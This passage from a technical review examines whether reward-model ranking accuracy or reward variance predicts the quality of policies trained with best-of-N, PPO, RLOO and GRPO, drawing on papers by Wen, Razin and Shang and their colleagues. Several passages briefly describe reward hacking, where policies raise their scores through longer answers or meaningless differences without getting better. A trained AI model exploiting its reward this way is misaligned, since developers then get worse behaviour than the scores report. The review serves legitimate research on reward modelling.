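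Despite its name, a higher drop ratio means a better policy and less regret. The paper is confusing on this point because the sentence below the formula swaps the two policies, which would turn 0.75 into 1.33 and make higher values worse. Wen and colleagues also write that accuracy is "positively related to policy regret", although the ratio rises with accuracy and regret falls. Their measure for picking the best of five answers confirms that higher is better, because they describe it as a special case of the ratio and its formula puts the proxy's pick in the numerator.

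### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between accuracy and the ratio was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO. Kendall's tau was 0.656 for best-of-N and 0.465 for PPO. Ignoring ties, this means the more accurate proxy also had the higher ratio in about 83% of pairs of proxies for best-of-N and 73% for PPO.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether accuracy identifies the best reward model. For each gold reward, they took the most accurate proxy and ranked its policy against the policies from the other proxies. They then calculated the mean reciprocal rank, in which first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. It was 0.633 for best-of-N and 0.517 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for choosing one of nine proxies at random. The most accurate proxy therefore tended to give one of the better policies, though often not the best.

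A developer who chose between these reward models by accuracy would do much better than one who chose at random. Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak, which doesn't fit these numbers well. Nor does the stronger claim in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which cites their work in discussing a "lack of correlation" between reward models' reported performance and that of the trained policies.

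The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.752 for best-of-N and 0.640 for PPO, so a straight-line relationship with accuracy accounts for only 57% of the variation in the ratio for best-of-N and 41% for PPO. In the plots, reward models with similar accuracy led to clearly different ratios.

Swapping the gold and proxy models lets us compare outcomes at exactly the same accuracy, because if model A agrees with model B on 80% of pairs, B also agrees with A on 80%. However, the ratios showed no obvious symmetry under either method, and PPO produced more extreme values.

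The normal model from the previous section doesn't predict this asymmetry. Under that model, the ratio for best-of-N equals ρ, the correlation between the two models' scores, regardless of N or which model is the gold reward. Accuracy would then predict the outcome perfectly.

### Which prompts to test on

In the main test, Wen and colleagues measured accuracy and policy quality on the same prompts. Developers often can't do this, because a benchmark's prompts differ from the ones they train on.

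Wen and colleagues split the prompts into five categories. For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, while accuracy on the other categories had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with that outcome. Matching the category also helped for code, but by less. For chat and safety, accuracy on a set of harder chat prompts predicted the outcome at least as well as accuracy on the category itself.

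With PPO, measuring accuracy on the same category of prompts as the outcome didn't reliably give a higher correlation. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.15 with the outcome on mathematics, lower than the 0.31 for accuracy on safety. Best-of-N handles each prompt separately, but Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO training, since all of them update the same policy.

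They also had GPT-4o reword some of the test prompts or replace them with new ones from the same category. The correlation for PPO fell steadily as the share of changed prompts grew, while the correlation for best-of-N was less sensitive to paraphrasing. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also found that the choice of prompts matters for policy gradient training. Accuracy on examples from the training set predicted which reward model would give the better policy, but accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, was much less predictive.

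### Which answers to compare

Razin and colleagues' warning about benchmarks built from other models' answers suggests that accuracy might predict best when measured on the policy's own answers. Wen and colleagues tested this by sampling new answers from four models, including the starting policy, and recalculating the rank correlations.

| Source of the test answers | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
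| RewardBench's original answers, from various models | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B, the starting policy | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

On-policy answers gave the lowest correlation for best-of-N and the highest for PPO. The figures for single models are averages over 64 resampled test sets, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05, so the lead for PPO could be due to chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that on-policy answers may not be necessary. But they tested only answers from the policy before training, and PPO changes the policy's answers during training.

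The quality of the compared answers had a clearer effect. Wen and colleagues sorted several answers to each prompt into bins by gold score, then built test sets in which the better answer came from one bin and the worse answer from another. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-N when the pairs contained a middling answer and a poor one, and the outcome of PPO when they contained a good answer and a middling one.

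The best-of-N result is surprising, because picking one of 1,280 answers should depend on how well the reward model orders the very best ones. One possible reason is that these reward models differ mainly in the amount of label noise. Any pairs that measure the noise precisely will then predict the outcome, even if the reward model never has to compare such answers in practice. If so, the advice to compare middling answers with poor ones might not work for reward models that misrank only the best answers.

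### More answers per prompt

Wen and colleagues next ranked five answers to each prompt instead of two and tried several measures. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the outcome.

| Measure | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two answers | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five answers | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's tau, five answers | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| NDCG, five answers | 0.655 | 0.658 |
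| Gain from picking the best of five | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Chatterjee's ξ, five answers | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Ranking five answers raised the correlation for accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.03, but made it more stable. Its standard deviation across test sets fell from 0.039 to 0.015 for best-of-N and from 0.047 to 0.018 for PPO. Much of the benefit may come from having ten pairs per prompt instead of one.

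The choice of ranking measure made little difference. Chatterjee's ξ, a newer rank correlation, did best, but by less than its own standard deviation. It also can't distinguish a perfect ordering from its exact reversal, so it is safe only for reward models known to beat chance. NDCG did no better than accuracy, even though it gives more weight to the top of the list. A list of five may be too short for this weighting to help. The best of five random answers is at the 83rd percentile on average, while the best of 1,280 is above the 99.9th.

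Expected calibration error, which compares the win rates implied by score differences with the actual ones, barely correlated with the outcome. This makes sense for best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores.

Every measure in the table except calibration has a slightly higher correlation for PPO than for best-of-N. This undercuts the claim that best-of-N is easier to predict because it is more stable, which Wen and colleagues use to explain their main result.

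For a fixed total number of answers, Wen and colleagues found that a benchmark generally worked better with more answers per prompt than with more prompts. A thousand answers make 500 pairs if each prompt has two, but 2,000 pairs if each prompt has five. As the test set grew, the advantage shrank and the correlation approached a ceiling, so measuring accuracy more precisely can't make it a perfect predictor.

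This calculation changes with human labels, because annotators have to make the comparisons. Sorting five answers takes about seven comparisons and gives ten ordered pairs, so each comparison yields about 1.4 pairs instead of one. Wen and colleagues simulated annotators who make mistakes, choosing the better answer 88% of the time when its gold score was one point higher. With the same number of comparisons, using more answers per prompt still helped best-of-N, though the benefit soon faded when the budget was small. Using more answers gave no significant advantage for PPO.

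Other work supports using several comparisons per prompt. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing a wide range of good and bad answers from a variety of models, and keeping the two answers in each comparison as similar as possible apart from correctness. The same group's earlier paper, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, compares one chosen solution with several rejected ones. Scores on its benchmark correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly.

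### When the gold score falls

Wen and colleagues also asked whether accuracy can predict over-optimisation. They started with the case that Gao and colleagues analysed, where the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise. They defined the degree of over-optimisation as the gold score after optimisation divided by the proxy score, with each score measured relative to its average. This name is misleading too, because a higher value means less over-optimisation.

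They calculate the expected relationship with accuracy numerically, but the formula from the previous section gives it exactly. The degree equals ρ², and therefore

degree = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy))

The expected value, ρ², is 0.21 at 65% accuracy, 0.50 at 75% and 0.90 at 90%. The best-of-N results included outliers far from this curve. Wen and colleagues normalised the scores first, which might explain part of the mismatch. If they gave the gold and proxy scores the same spread, the expected value is ρ instead of ρ², or 0.71 at 75% accuracy.

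The wrong curve wouldn't explain why the gold score fell in some experiments. Independent normal noise can never make it fall. When the gold standard was the reward model trained on clean labels, the gold score hardly dropped as the KL divergence grew. It fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold standard was the model trained with 15% of the labels flipped, even for proxies about as accurate as some in the first case.

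This comparison changes the gold reward as well as the proxies. A gold model trained on noisy labels may give unreliable scores to unusual answers, and 1,280 samples will include some of these. A fall in the gold score might therefore reflect errors in the gold model. Human judges would have to check whether the answers had become worse.

Kim and colleagues also warn against judging a benchmark only by how well it predicts over-optimisation. In their tests, benchmarks that correlated extremely highly with over-optimisation correlated less with some measures of downstream performance.

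### Would the correlation hold for other reward models?

Many developers use a KL penalty, unlike in the main PPO runs here. Wen and colleagues repeated the PPO test with several penalties:

| KL penalty | Spearman's rho | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.375 |

A moderate penalty made accuracy better at predicting the overall order of the policies but worse at identifying the best one. Wen and colleagues argue that the penalty makes training more stable but limits how much a policy can gain from the best reward model.

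The first row uses the same reward models and penalty as the main test, yet the rank correlation is 0.484 instead of 0.610. Wen and colleagues don't explain the difference. If it comes from repeating the training, chance could account for much of the apparent effect of the penalty, as well as the gap between PPO and best-of-N in the main test.

How the errors were created may matter more. Random flips tend to cancel out over many comparisons because they have no pattern, but human errors often follow one, such as a preference for longer answers, and so don't cancel out. The flips also probably change the spread of scores along with accuracy. PPO responds to both, so an effect of the spread might be mistaken for an effect of accuracy.

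The main test also compares reward models with widely varying amounts of noise, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. If the range of accuracies were half as wide and the scatter around the trend stayed the same, the Pearson correlation would fall from 0.75 to 0.50 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.38 for PPO. A developer choosing between several good reward models is likely to face such a narrow range.

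Wen and colleagues did test reward models that differed in other ways, though only with best-of-N. One group used Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A second group used the same base model but different amounts of training data, from a tenth of the dataset to all of it. The correlation was much lower in the second group. They think this may be because those reward models were so similar. They also used published reward models to choose among 32 answers from Llama 3 and had GPT-4o grade the choices on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks. RewardBench accuracy correlated positively with the grades, but again reward models of similar accuracy led to different results.

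One reason may be that some reward models are easier to exploit than others. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes full training runs with reward models of several sizes and compares the resulting policies on ArenaHard, a chatbot benchmark. The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best results, but a higher RewardBench score didn't always mean a better policy. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, while with the largest model, answer length was much more stable.

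The synthetic experiment could easily miss such a problem. All ten reward models share a base model and, apart from the flips, the same training data, so the gold model may overrate long answers too.

An answer key avoids this problem on tasks with checkable answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared two learned rewards built on the same language model, using an answer key to check 25,600 of the policy's answers in each training run. The better reward had an average calibration error of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the other, and stayed accurate as the policy changed. But only part of this advantage carried over to the trained policy.

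## Accurate reward models that train slowly

Wen and colleagues varied how often a reward model ranks answers correctly. Razin and colleagues also varied how far apart its scores were, in a paper released in March 2025 and published at the NeurIPS conference later that year. They argue that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy very slowly if it gives the policy's usual answers nearly equal scores.

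Their theorems support this, but the effect depends on the scale of the scores, which a developer can change. Their experiments show that accuracy is not enough to identify the best reward model, but not that the spread of the scores is a better guide.

### How the spread of scores limits speed

Razin and colleagues measure the spread for one prompt at a time:

reward variance = the average of (r(y) − average score)² over answers y that the policy gives

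The variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. An answer that the policy almost never gives adds little to the variance unless its score is extreme. Bailleux and colleagues reported a similar quantity, score separation, but for a fixed list of candidates instead of the policy's own answers.

The main theorem covers training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. For the average reward on a prompt to rise by a given amount, training needs a time of at least

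C / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

where the average runs over the training prompts and uses the policy as it was at the start. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to the gold reward as well as to the reward model's own score, because low variance keeps the policy's parameters from moving far. Razin and colleagues also prove a stronger limit for a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. The power is then 1/2, and the same drop raises the minimum time 32-fold.

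The cause is the same as in the ice example. If all the likely answers have almost the same score, their advantages are tiny, however well the scorer ranks them.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues had already proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) that the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the scores to the power 2/3. This bound left open whether a tiny gradient could grow quickly after the first few steps. The 2025 proof shows that it can't, because the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient.

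The theorem sets only a minimum training time, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. It also can't be used to predict how long real training takes, because the formula for C divides by eight times the square of the maximum answer length, or about 2 million for the 512 tokens used in the experiments.

Low variance can also come from the policy. In three of the seven text-generation datasets that Razin, Zhou and colleagues tested, the starting policy gave about equally poor answers to many of the prompts. Reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to these prompts. Fine-tuning the policy on example answers first helped. For some datasets, after fine-tuning on examples for 1% of the prompts, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on examples for all of them.

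### Three answers and two scorers

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt. Scorer A ranks all three pairs correctly, while scorer B gets one pair wrong by putting answer 1 above answer 2.

| Answer | Probability | True value | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |

For a tabular policy, the gradient changes the adjustable number behind each answer by

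push = probability × (score − average score)

The average score is 0.495 under A and 0.16 under B. The pushes on the three answers are −0.003, 0.0015 and 0.0015 under A, compared with −0.036, −0.048 and 0.084 under B. To find how fast the average true value rises at the first step, we multiply each push by the answer's probability and by the difference between its true value and the average true value (0.25), and add up the results:

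- Under A, the rate is 0.00045 + 0.00011 + 0.00011 = 0.000675.
- Under B, the rate is 0.0054 − 0.0036 + 0.0063 = 0.0081.

B raises the true value 12 times as fast as A, although its mistake slows it somewhat. Its reward variance is 0.0804, about 1,800 times that of A, so the two differ far more in variance than in speed.

If we divide each scorer's values by their standard deviation on this prompt, which is 0.0067 for A and 0.284 for B, the rates become 0.101 for A and 0.029 for B, so training on A is about 3.5 times as fast. This is possible because A's scores are the true values multiplied by 0.02, plus 0.49, so training on the rescaled scores is equivalent to training on the true values.

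In this example, A's only problem is the scale of its scores. A developer with only this prompt could fix it by multiplying the scores by 50.

The second theorem in Razin and colleagues has a similar weakness. For any starting policy, they construct a perfectly accurate reward model that trains as slowly as one likes, and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains much faster. With 1,000 possible answers, the inaccurate model may rank only 0.2% of pairs correctly. It gives a high score to one good answer and orders nearly everything else wrongly. In their proof, the slow model's scores all fall within a narrow range, which could be widened by multiplying the scores.

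The fast model can also train slowly. The proven limit on its training time is inversely proportional to the starting probability of the good answer, and a language model may produce any particular long text with a probability far below one in a billion.

Multiplying all the scores by the same number can't help if they are well spread on some prompts and close together on others. Razin and colleagues used a reward model with this uneven spread in their main experiment.

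### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, first fine-tuned to follow instructions. ArmoRM, a published reward model, served as the gold reward. The experiments used about 41,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, with 80% for training reward models and the rest for training the policy with RLOO.

Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on pairs labelled by the gold reward. The models differed in how many of the training prompts came with on-policy answers instead of UltraFeedback's original ones. They made a sixth model by dividing the gold reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts used to train the policy. This kept the model perfectly accurate but brought its scores on those prompts very close together.

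| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the flat model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with most of the less accurate models. Early in training, the policy improved faster with one of the trained reward models than with the gold reward.

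#### One scale for all prompts

Before training, Razin and colleagues scored ten answers to each of 500 prompts with each reward model, then divided the model's rewards by the standard deviation of those 5,000 scores. The 5,000 scores then have a variance of 1, so the reward variances in the table are roughly the share of the total variance that is among answers to the same prompt. That share is 63% for the first model and 26% for the gold reward.

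The rest comes from differences between prompts, which the baseline removes during training. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would still raise the overall standard deviation, and dividing by that deviation would lower the reported reward variance. Part of the gold reward's low variance may come from such constants.

Rescaling all rewards by the same factor also can't fix the flat model. Its average variance of 0.111 implies about 0.22 on the untouched half of the prompts, close to the gold reward's 0.256, and practically zero on the other half. Training with the flat model is much like training with the gold reward on half as many prompts, so slower learning is unsurprising. This result proves that perfect accuracy isn't sufficient for fast training, but real reward models are unlikely to fail in exactly this way. Razin and colleagues say that changing the share of prompts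 or the shrinking factor didn't significantly alter the trends.

They also tried multiplying the rewards in preliminary tests, and found the same trends. They suggest that this amplifies noise in the gradient. A simpler explanation is that they used Adam, which adjusts each update for the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying every reward by the same factor does little except make the KL penalty relatively weaker. Razin, Zhou and colleagues point out that Adam works on whole batches, so it doesn't help a low-variance prompt that shares a batch with high-variance ones.

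#### What the correlations rest on

Razin and colleagues then correlated properties of the reward models with the increase in gold reward after one epoch, which in their software covers half of the training prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.834 for reward variance, −0.283 for on-policy accuracy and −0.507 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. Averaging reward variance with accuracy gave the highest correlation, 0.940.

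The reported rank correlations are values that six items can produce, so these figures appear to come from only six reward models. With so few models, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.834 would run from about 0.07 to 0.98.

The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy comes from the flat model. Among the five trained models, reward variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, so either would predict the results about equally well. The two measures diverge only in the flat model, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow.

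The rank correlations fit only one order of the six models, from best to worst: the models with 50%, 75%, 100% and 25% on-policy pairs, then the flat model, then the model with no on-policy pairs. The flat model therefore beat one of the trained models after one epoch, and the model with the highest variance came third.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B in four versions. The table shows the Pearson correlations with the increase in gold reward.

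| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different scaling of rewards | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |

Reward variance predicted the outcome much less well in the smaller model. The combined measure did best in four of the five experiments, and in the fifth its Pearson correlation was slightly above that of variance alone. These results support the modest claim that a reward model needs both reasonable accuracy and some spread in its scores. The exact weighting of accuracy and variance means little, because the size of the variance depends on how one scales the scores.

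In the version with different scaling, which bears most directly on the theory, Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by the square root of its average reward variance, so that all the models had the same average variance during training. The theorem then gives every reward model the same minimum time, so it can't explain the remaining differences between them. The correlation uses the variances from the original scaling.

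Reward variance correlated much more strongly with the increase in the reward model's own score, at 0.982 for Pythia-2.8B. Part of this correlation is automatic, because if two reward models rank answers identically but one spaces its scores twice as widely, the same change in the policy raises that model's score twice as much. The gold reward doesn't have this problem because its scale stays the same for every policy.

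#### Fast at first, worse later

The trained reward models' advantage didn't last. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner than it did under the perfectly accurate models, and in some runs it fell. The models that did well on UltraFeedback answers but poorly on the policy's own answers were especially prone to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without giving better answers.

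At a given gold reward, a policy trained with a perfectly accurate reward model also had a lower KL divergence from its starting point than policies trained with less accurate models. A developer limited to a short training run might therefore choose a less accurate model with widely spaced scores, while one who wants to stay close to the original policy has more reason to choose an accurate model.

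### Different policies, different reward models

Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model. Suppose the policy in the earlier example gave the three answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. Training with scorer B was fast because of answer 3, which this policy hardly ever gives. The first training step with scorer B would now lower the true value at a rate of 0.0057, because it mainly shifts probability from answer 2 to answer 1, which is worse. The first step with scorer A would still raise the true value, at a rate of 0.0006.

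Razin and colleagues prove a more general version, using two reward models that each give a high score to a different good answer. Training with either model is quick if the policy already gives that model's high-scoring answer reasonably often, but can be arbitrarily slow if the policy almost never does.

Razin and colleagues tested this in practice by using RLOO to train six policies with each of four published reward models. The table shows the average increase in gold reward over three runs, with the highest in each row in bold. "Fine-tuned" means that they fine-tuned the policy on UltraFeedback, and "Instruct" means the developer's instruction-following version.

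| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
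| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The differences between the top two results for Pythia-1B and among all four for Llama-3.2-3B Instruct are within the variation between runs. But the two 1-billion-parameter Llama policies give clear evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy. RM-Tulu beat GRM-Llama by 0.042 on the fine-tuned version and lost to it by 0.027 on the Instruct version, and the standard deviations between runs were at most 0.014.

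Reward variance would have been a poor way to choose among these four reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and it always produced the largest increase in its own score, but it never gave the best gold reward. Its on-policy accuracy was the lowest in every case, at 64% to 68%.

Choosing the reward model with the highest RewardBench score would have given the best result for four of the six policies. Choosing by on-policy accuracy would have done so for three, with a tie for first place on a fourth. These counts come from only four reward models, but they don't fit the description in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), which credits Razin and colleagues with showing that variance matters more than accuracy.

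### Rescaling within each prompt

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, the operation that reversed the result for scorers A and B. This should also fix the flat model's slow training. On any one prompt, the flat model's scores are the gold reward's scores multiplied by a constant, and the division cancels that constant. The two should then train the policy identically, apart from the effects of the KL penalty and any small number the software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

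Razin and colleagues didn't report this test. They ran GRPO only with the four published reward models, on the three 1-billion-parameter policies. The best reward model still depended on the policy, but the results don't show an advantage for high variance. Pythia-1B improved most with GRM-Gemma, which had the lowest variance of the four. The fine-tuned Llama policy improved about equally with all of them, and the Instruct version improved most with GRM-Llama, which was the most accurate on that policy's answers.

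*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, GRPO's division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores, so the update depends on which answer scored higher but not on how much higher. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt for RLOO and seem to have done the same for GRPO. If so, the spacing of the scores could influence the GRPO runs only through the KL penalty.

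In the three-answer example, two-answer GRPO makes scorer B harmful at first. When the original policy gives two different answers, they are answers 1 and 2 in two thirds of cases, and B ranks this pair wrongly. So although B ranks two of the three pairs correctly, its on-policy accuracy is only 33%. Averaged over the pairs the policy might sample, the first GRPO step under B lowers the true value half as fast as the step under A raises it. The harm is temporary because B ranks answer 3 above both others, so the policy eventually comes to favor it. With exact gradients and no rescaling, B's large score for answer 3 outweighed its mistake from the start.

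Ranking accuracy therefore measures almost exactly what this form of GRPO uses in training, as long as it is measured on the policy's current answers.

#### Which noise does rescaling amplify?

Rescaling the scores doesn't change the ratio of gradient to noise, although a common objection is that it amplifies noise. The noise comes from sampling a few answers instead of calculating the exact gradient, and it grows or shrinks in proportion to the scores. If we multiply scorer A's values by 50, the gradient and its sampling error both grow by a factor of 50.

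Dividing scorer A's scores by their standard deviation would not correct errors in them, because it would enlarge the errors along with the real differences. Suppose each of A's three scores had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, perhaps from irrelevant details of wording. A would then put answers 1 and 2 in the wrong order 24% of the time. Errors of the same size would almost never change the order under B, whose closest scores are 0.1 apart.

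*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient for a prompt, and it reflects the same distinction. The bound is proportional to the noise divided by the reward variance, so prompts with low variance get the least reliable updates. When the noise term is zero, the bound is zero too.

The objection therefore applies to most learned reward models, whose small score differences may be mostly error, but not to a reward model that ranks perfectly, however close its scores. For most learned reward models, low variance can be a useful warning that the model can't distinguish between the policy's answers, and rescaling would hide that warning.

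Work on image generators describes this problem. When a reward model gives similar images almost the same score, GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation and makes large updates, which *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls "illusory advantage". The generator then learns to optimize for meaningless differences. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that scores from two widely used image reward models vary very little within a prompt, and warns that the scores can keep rising while the images get worse.

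Some developers of language models have dropped the division for similar reasons. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with a learned reward model and removed the division because it amplifies noise in finely graded rewards. Their full method beat standard GRPO on both quality and variety. However, it also rewards answers for differing from one another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division.

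The choice may matter less when a program checks the answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested GRPO on GSM8K with a language model of about a billion parameters. Removing both the division and GRPO's adjustment for answer length gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. The differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

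Other methods use the spread to decide which prompts to train on. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, changes which groups of answers contribute to the update. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a policy gradient step is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance, and favours prompts with high variance. Using reward variance to compare prompts is safer than using it to compare reward models, because all the scores come from the same scorer. But a prompt could still have high variance because the scorer makes large errors on it.

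## Ranking errors that do not harm training

Razin and colleagues showed that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong score can train a policy faster than the true reward would. They sort errors into harmful, benign and beneficial, according to how they affect the true reward during policy gradient training. They then build a version of ranking accuracy that ignores some of the errors unlikely to do harm.

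The argument about training holds up well in small examples. The new accuracy measure is less convincing, because it was clearly the better predictor for only one of the four policies tested.

### Where the probability goes

As in the previous section, the push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. Shang and colleagues use an example with five answers, one good, one mediocre and three bad. In the version below, the true rewards average 0 at the start. The last column shows the pushes if the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of −1.

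| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Push under the true reward | Push with the mediocre answer scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 0.15 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

An answer that scores below the average gets a negative push. With exact gradients, the average score never falls during training, so the push stays negative. If the reward model gave one of the bad answers −0.5 instead of −1, the push on it would change from −0.15 to −0.09, and the policy would still move away from it. Shang and colleagues therefore call an error benign if the answer it affects scores below the average. The exception is an error that puts the best answer below the average, because the policy then learns to avoid that answer.

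Errors on improbable answers are also mostly benign, because each answer's contribution to the update is weighted by its probability. This holds even with exact gradients, which include every answer whether or not the policy samples it. But the formal guarantee weakens exponentially with training time. Suppose the error can be as large as 2 and training runs for 17 units of time, roughly what the faster run below needs. The guarantee then keeps the policy within one percentage point of where the true reward would have taken it only if the wrongly scored answers start with a total probability below about 10^(−76). The theory also assumes that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, so it does not cover the enormous scores for rare texts in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

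### Stalling on a mediocre answer

Under the true reward, the best answer scores 1 above the average and the mediocre answer scores 0.8 above it. But the mediocre answer is ten times as probable, so training pushes it up eight times as strongly. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the rise in the mediocre answer's probability makes the best answer less likely.

Solving the equations numerically, with the step size of 0.1 that Shang and colleagues used, gives approximately these results:

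| Steps | Best answer, true reward | Average true reward | Best answer, mediocre scored −1 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 40 | 2.7% | 0.55 | 9% | −0.02 |
| 120 | 1.3% | 0.72 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 170 | 1.0% | 0.75 | 93% | 0.90 |

The average true reward reaches 0.9 after about 170 steps of training on the wrong score, but takes more than 300,000 steps with the true reward, because the best answer's probability first sinks to about 0.02%. By then nearly every answer is the mediocre one, the average true reward is close to 0.8, and the push on the best answer is only about 0.00004.

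Shang and colleagues call the wrong score a beneficial error because it steers the policy away from the mediocre answer. The benefit appears only after about 120 steps. Until then, the true reward gives better answers on average, and the wrong score initially makes answers slightly worse. A short training run would therefore do better with the true reward.

You couldn't tell from the reward variance at the start that training is faster with the wrong score here, since the variance is 0.19 with that score and 0.82 under the true reward. The variance under the true reward collapses later, as the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

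The same mechanism makes some errors harmful without any reward hacking. Suppose the second answer is really as bad as the other three, but the reward model wrongly scores it 0.8. The policy then gives a bad answer almost every time for hundreds of thousands of steps. Yet the reward model scores the best answer above all the others, so it correctly ranks every pair that truly differs in quality. The more familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which can lead the policy to give the bad answer permanently.

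Researchers had seen this kind of stall before. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a simulation in which a policy spent about 8 million steps near an inferior choice after a bad start. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls the effect a "gravity well" and notes that an update can lower the probability of the best choice. According to Shang and colleagues, the earlier analysis showed that a policy that strongly prefers an inferior answer takes a long time to leave it, but did not show how that preference develops.

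Another remedy keeps the correct score and changes the training algorithm. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, weight each answer's contribution by the product of its advantage and its surprisal, which is larger for less probable answers. They prove that a limiting version of this method removes the trap near inferior choices when every choice has its own adjustable number. The proof doesn't extend to networks that share parameters between choices, but in a test on images of handwritten digits, such a network recovered from bad starts faster with this method than with the standard gradient.

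### What the theorem assumes

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long, using a much simpler setting than a real training run:

- There is only one prompt, with a finite set of answers.
- The policy is a linear softmax. Each answer has a fixed list of features, and its probability is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of them. Training changes only the weights.
- Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.
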